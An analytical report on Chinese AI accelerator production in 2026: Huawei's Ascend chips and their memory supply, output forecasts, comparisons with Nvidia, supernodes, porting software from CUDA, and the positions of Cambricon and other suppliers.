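Huawei has announced two kinds of its own memory, which Tom's Hardware says it developed with CXMT. The slower one goes into the Ascend 950PR, a version of the 950 for the part of inference in which a model reads the user's request. Huawei calls this memory HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper kind used in phones, because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, but CXMT can make enough LPDDR for hundreds of thousands of 950PRs.

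The faster memory is for the 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026. It is unclear who makes this memory. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer had HBM in volume yet and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming a source. CXMT may be making a special type for Huawei, or some of the memory may be foreign.

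The 950PR also matters for TrendForce's forecast. TrendForce describes high-end chips as relying heavily on HBM, and about half of the chips Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 are 950PRs. With 236,000 foreign chips, DigiTimes's 2.123 million Chinese high-end chips make up 90% of the total. If 750,000 of the Chinese chips are 950PRs, excluding them lowers the domestic share to 85%.

### Foreign parts and how long they last

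Much of Huawei's earlier output depended on parts from Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. SemiAnalysis counted enough dies for 800,000 single-die 910B chips and just over 1 million 910C chips, and expected the dies to run out by about mid-2026.

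Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million between 2 December 2024, when the US government announced controls on HBM, and the end of that month, when companies had to comply fully. A teardown of a 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

SemiAnalysis expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks it lasted longer, estimating that Huawei entered 2026 with enough stockpiled and smuggled memory for about 430,000 more 910Cs and will use it all this year. Huawei would then depend on Chinese memory and new smuggling.

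Replacing that stock will be hard. By Epoch AI's measure, 430,000 910Cs have as much computing power as about 670,000 950DTs. With four stacks in each chip and one package in five failing, making that many 950DTs would take about 3.4 million stacks. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make only 2 million in all of 2026.

Smuggled memory is the most uncertain part of the supply. SemiAnalysis alleges that two distributors shipped non-functional processors with HBM attached so that buyers in China could use the memory. It believes this trade stopped in 2025, after SemiAnalysis drew attention to it. Stan describes similar decoy processors, and a route through Hong Kong, in late 2026. Epoch AI estimated the quantity by assuming that unusually high revenue at the distributors came from HBM sales at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. It estimates that this year's smuggled supply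 is enough for only 80,000 accelerators.

### Estimates of Chinese output in 2026

The published estimates differ partly because some cover only Huawei and others cover the whole industry.

| Source | What it covers | 2026 estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 | CXMT's expected HBM stacks, at eight per 910C |
| Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025 | Huawei | 1 million, or 2 million in a high case | top of the public estimates for 2025 plus growth, doubled for the high case |
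| Epoch AI, 2026 | Huawei | 1.5 million | total of each source of memory |
| DigiTimes, 2026 | high-end chips from all Chinese vendors | 2.123 million | not given |
| IDC, October 2026 | all accelerators from Chinese vendors | about 1.28 million in the first half, about 3.2 million implied for the year | count of shipments |
| Bernstein | sales by Chinese companies | $19 billion | comparison of supply and demand |
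| Morgan Stanley | domestic sales | about $21 billion | not given |

SemiAnalysis was clearly too pessimistic. It expected Huawei to make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than the 805,000 SemiAnalysis counted for 2025, and fewer than 1 million unless Huawei got more foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2026. Huawei sold a chip with slower memory, which SemiAnalysis had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference, and some of the foreign HBM stock remained.

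The US government's estimate for 2025 was even further off. In June of that year, the Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. IDC later counted 812,000 from Huawei alone. The department may have left out chips with TSMC dies, which would explain some of the difference.

Epoch AI's estimate, the most detailed, is 1.5 million chips. It includes 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory, and 320,000 950DTs, of which 240,000 have Chinese HBM and 80,000 have smuggled HBM. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. The two figures aren't fully independent, since Epoch AI's number of 950PRs also comes from a report of Huawei's plans.

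The total may be a little high. To reach it, Huawei would have to ship more than 900,000 chips in the second half of the year, over 60% more than IDC counted in the first. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM also looks optimistic, because CXMT is only now starting limited production of HBM3E. Without those chips, Huawei would make 1.26 million and would have to ship only about 20% more in the second half than in the first.

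### Compared with Nvidia's worldwide sales

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. The average Nvidia chip has the computing power of 3.9 H100s, compared with 0.6 for the average Huawei chip, so Nvidia's shipments would have about 26 times as much computing power in total. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's total is only 6% of Nvidia's. In the Council on Foreign Relations's main case, with 1 million Huawei chips, the figure is under 3%.

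According to IDC, Huawei shipped about 45% of Chinese accelerators in the first half of the year, and other Chinese companies shipped the rest. If the other companies' chips were as powerful as Huawei's on average, all Chinese companies together would produce the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100s in 2026, or less than 9% of Nvidia's output. The true figure is probably lower, because many of the other companies' chips are small inference cards.

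An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the reported stock of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong has about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make this year.

The gap is far wider for chips with only Chinese HBM. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. By 2028, Nvidia should have only 11 times as much usable HBM, but its newer chips should get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, so it would still produce about 100 times as much in total.

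These comparisons use peak arithmetic speed, which favours Nvidia. Memory bandwidth matters more when a model is generating its answer, and by that measure Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Those shares are two or three times the ones for arithmetic speed, but still very small.

### Fast growth and full order books

The optimists' best argument is that Chinese production has grown despite these limits. TrendForce sees Chinese foundries and packaging maturing, and IDC's figures for Huawei support this. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in an average half of 2025. If it makes 1.26 to 1.5 million in the whole year, its output will have grown by 55% to 85%. According to Tom's Hardware, TrendForce forecasts 83% growth for all Chinese high-end chips. In Epoch AI's breakdown, almost 1 million of Huawei's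 chips this year use memory that Chinese companies could have made, whereas most of its 2025 chips used foreign memory. That is a big change in one year, although three-quarters of those million chips are the slower 950PR.

SMIC is growing too. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), also in the Global Times, reports record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8% coming from customers in China. SMIC expects its depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment it has already bought, to rise by about 30% in 2026, according to RYT9's *SMIC มองอุตสาหกรรม AI ยังอยู่ช่วงเริ่มต้น*. A rise that large usually means a company has added a lot of new machines. But the AI-related products that SMIC credited for the strong quarter included power, memory and controller chips, which don't need its scarce advanced processes, so the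 results are weak evidence about how many AI accelerators it can make.

Demand for Chinese AI chips exceeds supply. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out there by late August. Huawei's shortage at home has also forced it to limit supplies abroad, according to a Reuters story relayed by Компьютерное Обозрение in *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026). Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller companies have raised prices by 20% to 50%. Higher memory costs explain part of the increase, but the companies would have struggled to pass those costs on if they had unsold stock.

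Huawei also moved the launch of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). But an earlier launch doesn't produce more memory, and Huawei announced it at the same event where it admitted the shortage.

TrendForce's forecast can be right even if order books are full, because market share counts only the chips that buyers receive. DigiTimes's forecast of 2.123 million Chinese high-end chips looks achievable if Huawei makes between 1.26 and 1.5 million of them and its competitors make the rest. A production shortfall is therefore unlikely to make the 90% forecast wrong in 2026.

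The forecasts for later years are harder to believe. Morgan Stanley expects 4.8 million Chinese AI chips in 2027. If each used four HBM stacks, they would require 24 million stacks after allowing for packaging losses, 12 times what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in 2026. CXMT's planned expansion would give it about 2.4 times as many HBM wafers in 2027 as in 2026, averaged over each year. Even if its yield rose immediately to SK Hynix's 70%, its output would grow only about sevenfold, to 14 million stacks. Morgan Stanley's forecast is plausible only if many of the chips use slower memory or China keeps getting a lot of foreign HBM.

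Bernstein forecasts that the value of Chinese output will grow almost fivefold between 2026 and 2028. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei produces the equivalent of just under 1 million H100s in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, barely more than the 880,000 Epoch AI expects this year using HBM from all sources. The 2028 figure is closer to a minimum than a forecast because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips like the 950PR. But Bernstein's forecast still requires either much faster progress at CXMT than Epoch AI assumes or customers willing to pay for millions of accelerators with slower memory. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that supply and demand for memory chips would probably come into balance only in mid-to-late 2028, RYT9 reports.

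## Whether Chinese chips can do the work of Nvidia's

Companies that manage to buy Chinese accelerators can run most AI models on them, though they usually need more chips and more electricity than they would with Nvidia's. On paper, Huawei's best chip of 2026 does arithmetic a little over half as fast as Nvidia's H200 and about a quarter as fast as the B300, one of Nvidia's leading chips. That is often enough for inference. Training the largest models is much harder, and some of China's best-known developers still seek Nvidia chips for it.

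### The main chips compared

The table gives computing speeds at 16-bit precision, a number format that all the chips support. These speeds are theoretical peaks without sparsity, and the link speeds count traffic in both directions. The Ascend figures come mainly from a Huawei white paper summarised by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, and from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Those for Cambricon's Siyuan 690 are unofficial market figures collected by Liao (2026) in *Inside Cambricon’s AI workload Test*. Nvidia's come from its own specifications.

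| Chip | Speed (teraflops) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 784 GB/s | not given |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 486 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | about 2,000 GB/s | under 600 W for a slightly slower card |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 547 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | about 2,000 GB/s | about 1,600 W with its share of the cabinet |
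| Cambricon Siyuan 690 | over 700 | 196 GB | not given | over 890 gigabits/s | not given |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 400 W |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2,250 | up to 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | up to 1,400 W |

The reported link speed of Cambricon's chip, 890 gigabits per second, may be wrong. It equals about 111 gigabytes per second, an eighth of the H200's speed. If the original figure was in gigabytes, the two chips' link speeds would be almost equal.

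A chip's arithmetic speed constrains training and prefill, the stage of inference in which the model processes the whole request at once. Memory bandwidth constrains decode, the stage that produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights (its learned numbers) from memory again for every token. A model that doesn't fit in one chip's memory has to be split across several, and in that case the speed of the links between them also matters. Power limits how many chips a data centre can run.

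A model made up of 30 billion 16-bit numbers, for example, fills 60 GB. Processing a 10,000-token request takes about 600 trillion calculations, and the chip must read all 60 GB to produce each token of the answer. The table shows the best each chip could do for a single user.

| Chip | Time to process the request | Speed of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1.2 seconds | 27 tokens per second |
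| Ascend 950DT | 1.1 seconds | 67 tokens per second |
| H20 | 4.1 seconds | 67 tokens per second |
| H200 | 0.6 seconds | 80 tokens per second |
| B300 | 0.3 seconds | 133 tokens per second |

The 950DT is nearly four times as fast as the H20 at prefill. The two chips are equally fast at decode, where even the H200 is only 20% faster. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* called the H20 "not very good for much", which is fair for training but too harsh for decode. The 950PR is weak at decode, so Huawei sells it for prefill and for recommending items such as products or videos to users.

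#### Makers' claims and measured speeds

Huawei's products fall somewhat short of its announcements. In the keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) promised a 950DT chip with 144 GB of memory and 1 petaflop (1,000 teraflops) at 8-bit precision. The specifications Huawei now gives for its Atlas 950 supernode work out to 96 GB and 0.92 petaflops per chip. Huawei lists only about 0.80 petaflops per chip for an air-cooled server with eight 950DTs.

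These speeds match those of two slower versions of the chip that the white paper describes, which have 32 and 28 working cores instead of 36. Huawei is probably selling dies with a few faulty cores switched off. The 36-core version may still be on sale in other products.

Huawei also claims that the Atlas 350, a card with a 28-core 950PR, is 2.87 times as fast as the H20 at 4-bit precision. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* says nobody can verify this, because the H20 doesn't support 4-bit calculations natively. But at 16-bit precision the Atlas 350 reaches 425 teraflops and the H20 148, a ratio of 2.87, so Huawei's figure most likely comes from that format. The Atlas 350 has only about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth.

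Independent measurements are scarce. Lockwood cites a report that the 910C reached 60% of an H100's inference performance in DeepSeek's research. The 910C's rated 16-bit speed is 79% of the H100's, so software or memory seems to have reduced its performance by about a quarter from what that rating would predict. The result covers one developer's workload on a chip that Huawei has since replaced.

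Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, was due in the second half of 2026 with 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than five times the 950DT's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in peak speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by next year. It also expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

### Making up for weaker chips with supernodes

A large model runs on many chips at once. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and they sit idle while they wait for data. In Nvidia's current racks, each of 72 chips can send 900 GB/s to the others, but only about 100 GB/s over the network to chips in another rack. A supernode extends the fast connections to more chips, so a model can use hundreds of slower chips without sending most of its traffic over the slow network.

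Huawei's best-documented supernode is the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, found that the supernode uses 4.1 times as much power as the GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The power figures below assume that the Nvidia rack draws 130 kilowatts.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
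| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Total speed at 16-bit precision | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Total memory | about 49 TB | about 14 TB |
| Power | about 530 kW | about 130 kW |

Each Huawei chip is about a third as fast as a Blackwell chip, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's, so its total speed is two-thirds higher. Huawei's system needs about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same amount of arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives a ratio of 2.3.

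The CloudMatrix's extra electricity is affordable. Nvidia racks with a total speed of 300 petaflops would draw about 217 kW, or 316 kW less than the CloudMatrix. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power would cost about $220,000 a year if the system ran constantly, less than 3% of its reported $8.2 million price. Patel and colleagues argue that power isn't a limiting factor in China, which since 2011 has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid.

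A shortage of chips is more serious, because one CloudMatrix uses 384 of them. The system also needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a similar 256-chip system in 2022 but never produced it, because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 960E, replaces 48,000 ordinary optical modules with 5,500 larger units placed close to the chips. Huawei (2026) claims that this saves more than 550 kW and doubles the time the system runs without a fault.

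Eric Xu told Yicai Global that supernodes and clusters are the only way around the limits of Chinese chipmaking (*Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026*, 2026). By September 2026, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with the 910C, and supernodes with the 950 were also in use (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026).

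#### Smaller systems than Huawei announced

Xu said in his speech that the Atlas 950, due in the last quarter of 2026, would have 8,192 of Huawei's 950DT chips and 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's coming Rubin rack. That rack has 72 Rubin chips, so Huawei would need about 114 times as many chips for 6.7 times the power. By Huawei's comparison, one Rubin chip has about 17 times the computing power of a 950DT.

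The largest configuration on Huawei's product page has 1,024 chips, an eighth of the number in the speech. It would have about 84% of the computing power of a single Rubin rack. Its 16 computing cabinets, each with 64 chips and drawing about 100 kW, would alone need about 1.6 megawatts. Huawei may still deliver the full system, but its announced size is a poor guide to what customers can buy now.

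Connecting 8,192 chips is also harder than the headline speed suggests. In the CloudMatrix 384, all chips can communicate at full speed at the same time. The larger design joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the system. Data for a distant chip therefore has to pass through shared connections that can become congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

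Most customers seem to want smaller systems. *From chips to systems* (Zhou and She, 2026) reports that most supernodes in use in China have fewer than 100 accelerators. Peng Li, chief technology officer of the chip designer MetaX, told Zhou and She that 64 accelerators are enough for many current models and that larger systems can mean unnecessary costs.

### Moving a model from CUDA to Chinese software

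Developers usually write a model in PyTorch, a free programming framework, rather than directly in CUDA. When the model runs on an Nvidia chip, the software works in layers:

1. PyTorch breaks the model into standard operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers.
2. For each operation, it calls a kernel, a small program written for the chip. Nvidia and outside developers have spent nearly two decades writing and tuning CUDA kernels.
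3. A communication library moves data between chips.
4. For inference, a serving program such as vLLM groups users' requests and manages the memory they need.

A Chinese chip needs a replacement for every layer below PyTorch. Huawei's main replacement for CUDA is CANN, which includes kernels, a compiler and a communication library. An add-on called torch_npu connects PyTorch to CANN. An ordinary operation may therefore need no new code, but if CANN lacks a fast kernel for it, somebody has to write one.

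Adapting Nvidia code to Ascend chips takes specialist work because the chips are organised differently. Each core in the Ascend 910B has one unit for matrix multiplication and two for other calculations, according to *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing models for Ascend. The programmer has to bring data into a small buffer, typically around 192 kilobytes, before the two other units can use it. Code that was fast on an Nvidia chip may have to divide its data quite differently.

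Serving software adds further work. Huawei's version of vLLM is a separate program that replaces large parts of the original. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study on Ascend, found that Huawei's version has only some of the features available with CUDA, and that these vary from version to version. A company that switches to Ascend can therefore lose a feature its service depends on, even if the model runs correctly.

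Cambricon's customers have to make a similar switch to its NeuWare software. Liao explains that they have to adapt PyTorch's operations to Cambricon's own instruction set, then test, debug and tune both training and inference. Work done for Huawei's chips doesn't carry over, so a company that buys from both has to port its software twice and maintain both versions. Some other Chinese chipmakers, such as Hygon, have designed their chips to make moving CUDA code easier.

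#### What one port required

*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) presents a model that interprets and generates images. Its developers trained, tested and served the model entirely on Ascend chips. They started from GPU code and describe three kinds of changes.

The first was easy. At the start of each program, they loaded a Huawei tool that redirects CUDA calls to the Ascend software, so they didn't have to rewrite every mention of CUDA. They also had to stop processes on the same server from writing to the same files.

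The second concerned kernels that combine several operations. The model uses an unusual pattern to control which parts of its input can influence each other, and the team had to choose a method that applied the pattern exactly. A mistake could make the model learn the wrong thing without stopping the program.

Memory was the hardest limit. The length of the sequences each chip could handle determined how efficiently the team could train on a fixed number of chips, so they reduced peak memory use to fit longer ones. None of these problems prevented the training, but the first change, which resembles "CUDA compatibility", would not have been enough on its own.

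#### How quickly new models run

Chipmakers now adapt important models to their chips much faster than they did two years ago. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Huawei's teams worked until the end of April to make inference on the 910B and 910C meet customers' needs, Xu said. Huawei and Cambricon announced support for DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp the day it was released that September.

Liao points out that this "Day 0 support" usually means only that the model runs. A company that wants to use the model in a large service also needs stability, debugging tools and engineers who can fix problems. The announcements are good evidence that Chinese chips can handle new model designs, but weak evidence of what serving those models costs.

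Huawei is making the move easier. Xu promised to open most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025, which would let outside developers fix or extend it. The 950 can also run code as many separate threads, as Nvidia's chips do, and read memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512. According to Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA*, a new version of the software, CANN Next, has made the chip more attractive to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

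### Inference

Inference suits Chinese chips better than training does. Users' requests are largely independent of each other, so a company can divide them among many small groups of chips. If one group fails, only its requests have to start again. The company also ports a model only once, so it can spread the engineering cost over millions of runs.

Low-precision formats also help. A model stored in 4-bit numbers needs a quarter of the memory it would in 16-bit numbers, and the chip fetches a quarter as much data for each token. The 950 supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that the 910C lacks. Lower precision can make a model's answers worse, so the benefit depends on how much quality the model loses.

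A representative of the server maker Lenovo told Zhou and She that Chinese customers already use supernodes mainly for inference. They are paying more attention to tokens per second and cost per token, and less to peak speed. A slow chip can compete on those measures if it is cheap enough. Cambricon's older Siyuan 590 reportedly has 80% to 90% of the effective performance of Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip, at about a third of the price of comparable Nvidia products.

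### Training

Slow or unreliable chips cause more trouble in training because all the chips work on one job. After each step they have to combine their results before any can continue, so one slow chip delays the rest. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 will have a failure about every four hours, and the developers may have to restart from a saved copy each time.

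#### Models from Chinese chips

Huawei has trained large language models on its own Ascend chips. According to its 2025 technical reports, it used 8,192 chips to train Pangu Ultra, which has 135 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and about 6,000 to train Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion. The training of Pangu Ultra MoE reached 30% of the chips' theoretical speed. Chinese chips can therefore train models at this scale, at least for a company that designs the chips and writes their software.

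Other developers have trained models on Huawei hardware, with help or on smaller projects. In January 2026, Z.AI announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei hardware. *Intern Lumina U2*, also an image model, followed in October. Neither shows that an outside company can train one of the largest language models on Huawei's Ascend chips without trouble.

The speech-technology company iFlytek shows how much work may be necessary. The computing platform it launched with Huawei in October 2023 at first trained models only about 30% as efficiently as an Nvidia cluster of similar size. Zhou and She report that this figure rose to between 84% and 93% after engineers improved the kernels and the way they divided the work. They don't name the Nvidia chip used for comparison, so the result doesn't show that Ascend comes close to Nvidia's latest generation. But it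 suggests that much of the initial disadvantage came from software.

DeepSeek had less success. It tried to train its R2 model on Ascend with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a training run, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The attempt used an earlier generation of Huawei's chips and software, so it is better evidence of the risk a developer takes than of what the 950DT can do.

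#### Moonshot's dependence on Nvidia

Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, appears to have relied on some of Nvidia's best chips. The US government says the company bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to train its models, Ferreira (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. By July, Moonshot was looking for more Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, a significantly larger model, according to Chen (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*.

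Some of this computing may have been done inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on a contract for 32 servers, which would hold 256 chips if each had eight. Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if they are genuine, 256 chips is a small number for training a leading model.

The new US rule on renting chips abroad, which took effect in November, quickly led Moonshot to cancel a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times.

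The estimate is secondhand and describes a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened yet. Moonshot could also have a reason to exaggerate if it wants Beijing to release more H200s. But the estimate is still informative, because Moonshot can already buy or rent Chinese chips. If it thought they were an adequate replacement, it would have little reason to expect such a long delay.

At November's rental price of about $7.19 an hour, $150 million would rent about 2,400 B300s for a year. Matching their 16-bit speed on paper would take roughly 10,000 Ascend 950DTs, before allowing for weaker software. That is only about 3% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but it is also about the largest cluster that Peng thinks China can broadly manage today. Moonshot would thus struggle less with the national supply of chips than with getting so many at once and making them work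 together.

Chips aren't the only cause of delays. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed the date partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new computing restrictions could push the release into 2027. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls, immature chip software and the distillation crackdown could together leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. It is unclear how much of that lag would come from chips alone.

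### Slower chips now or faster ones later

For a Chinese buyer, the useful comparison is between the chips it can get. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that buyers weigh Nvidia's large performance lead against uncertain supply and government pressure to avoid its products. A training run that takes three months on Nvidia chips and six on Chinese ones would still finish sooner on the Chinese chips if the Nvidia chips arrived more than three months after them.

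Prices inside China strengthen this argument. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But few mainland buyers can get Nvidia chips at normal prices. By October, an H200 with its share of a server cost them about $110,000. Even if the rest of the server doubled the 950DT's price to $40,000, $110,000 would buy 2.75 of them, which together would have 1.5 times the H200's arithmetic speed and 2.3 times its memory bandwidth.

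For inference, that is a strong case for buying Chinese chips. The case is weaker for training the most advanced models, where a company competes with American developers that have a steady supply of Nvidia chips. In the example above, a competitor could finish two training runs in the time one takes on Chinese chips, and use what it learned from the first to improve the second. The largest models also need clusters of tens of thousands of chips, which is more than Peng considers manageable in China. Moonshot kept seeking Blackwell chips despite the cost and legal risk, which is consistent with these disadvantages.

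The software gap may narrow as more developers have to use Chinese chips. Huawei fixes the faults and slow kernels they find, which leaves less work for the next developer. Epoch AI considers this a realistic way for CANN to become competitive but says the process has only just begun and CANN is still years behind CUDA. Better software would recover computing power that chips now waste, as it did at iFlytek, but it wouldn't raise the 950DT's peak speed or give it more memory.

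TrendForce's 90% forecast can be right even if Nvidia remains essential for training, since chips that Chinese developers rent abroad don't count towards the Chinese market. If the US rule ends those rentals, developers will have to train on Chinese chips, import Nvidia chips or release new models less often. Of these, only importing Nvidia chips would lower Chinese chips' share of the market.

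## Which Chinese chipmakers gain

Huawei gains far more than any other Chinese chipmaker, in both chips and revenue. Cambricon is less clearly the other main winner. It earns a large profit and has added more chips this year than any other large Chinese supplier except Huawei, but Alibaba's chip unit T-Head still ships more accelerators than Cambricon does. Some smaller companies have grown much faster than Huawei or Cambricon, from a very low base.

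### Who has added the most chips

IDC ranked T-Head second among Chinese suppliers for the first half of 2026, ahead of Cambricon, according to TechNode. The table shows approximate numbers of chips, calculated from IDC's market shares, with half of each company's 2025 total for comparison.

| Supplier | Half of 2025 total | January to June 2026 | Chips added | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 406,000 | 572,000 | 166,000 | 41% |
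| T-Head | 133,000 | about 140,000 | about 8,000 | about 5% |
| Cambricon | 58,000 | about 100,000 | about 42,000 | about 70% |
| Kunlunxin | 58,000 | about 80,000 | about 22,000 | about 40% |
| Hygon | 42,000 | about 60,000 | about 18,000 | about 45% |

Cambricon grew fastest of the five, but Huawei added about four times as many chips. T-Head's lead over Cambricon dates from 2025, and T-Head has hardly grown since. IDC rounds its market share figures, so T-Head may have added as many as 18,000 chips, but Cambricon would still have added more.

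DigiTimes's view that Huawei and Cambricon benefit most, which Tom's Hardware put in its headline, holds up if "benefit" means selling the most extra chips, but not if it means being the two largest suppliers. TrendForce puts internet companies' in-house chips in a separate group, so it doesn't compare T-Head with Cambricon when it names the leading suppliers.

### Huawei

Huawei sells its Ascend accelerators as cards, servers and supernodes. Its main products in 2026 are the older 910C and the 950PR, which has slower memory and went into mass production in March. Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story, reports that most of this year's orders are for the 950PR.

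ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have all ordered Huawei's Ascend chips in large numbers, according to The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue*. The orders followed the release of V4, a DeepSeek model optimised for Ascend chips. Huawei therefore has several very large customers and would suffer less than Cambricon from losing one.

Huawei has sharply raised its production plans for 2026. In 2025 it planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend range, according to a Bloomberg story cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). The later figure of 1.5 million chips, with two dies each, would require about 3 million dies. This increase is more plausible than it looks because the 950's dies are smaller.

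#### Revenue and what Huawei doesn't publish

Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The forecast comes from unnamed sources and is based on orders Huawei had received by the start of May. Customers can cancel orders, and Huawei may not be able to fill them all. But it could also earn more than $12 billion, because it has raised prices since then.

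The $12 billion forecast probably covers chips and cards rather than complete systems. It works out to $8,000 for each of 1.5 million chips, while the CloudMatrix 384 supernode costs about $21,000 per chip. If Huawei sold all its chips in systems at that price, it would take in about $32 billion.

Huawei isn't listed on a stock exchange. Its published accounts cover the whole group, which also sells phones and network equipment, and don't show what it earns from AI chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026) reports that group revenue rose 9.6% to 467.8 billion yuan ($69.6 billion) in the first half of 2026. Net profit fell to 23.8 billion yuan, mainly because of research spending and more expensive components.

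If Huawei's revenue in the second half matches the first, $12 billion of AI chips would be about 9% of its revenue for the year, so the fall in its overall profit is weak evidence of whether the chips make money. Outsiders also don't know how much each customer buys, what Huawei pays SMIC or how many unsold chips and parts it holds. Huawei clearly gains the most in sales volume and almost certainly in revenue, but nobody outside the company can say whether it gains the most in profit.

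### Cambricon

Cambricon began in March 2016 as a spin-off of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and went public in Shanghai in 2020. Its first important customer was Huawei, which used Cambricon's designs in phone processors until it developed its own. Cambricon was still losing money in early 2024. It made its first annual profit in 2025, earning 2.06 billion yuan on revenue of about 6.5 billion yuan, according to *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand* (Peddie, 2026).

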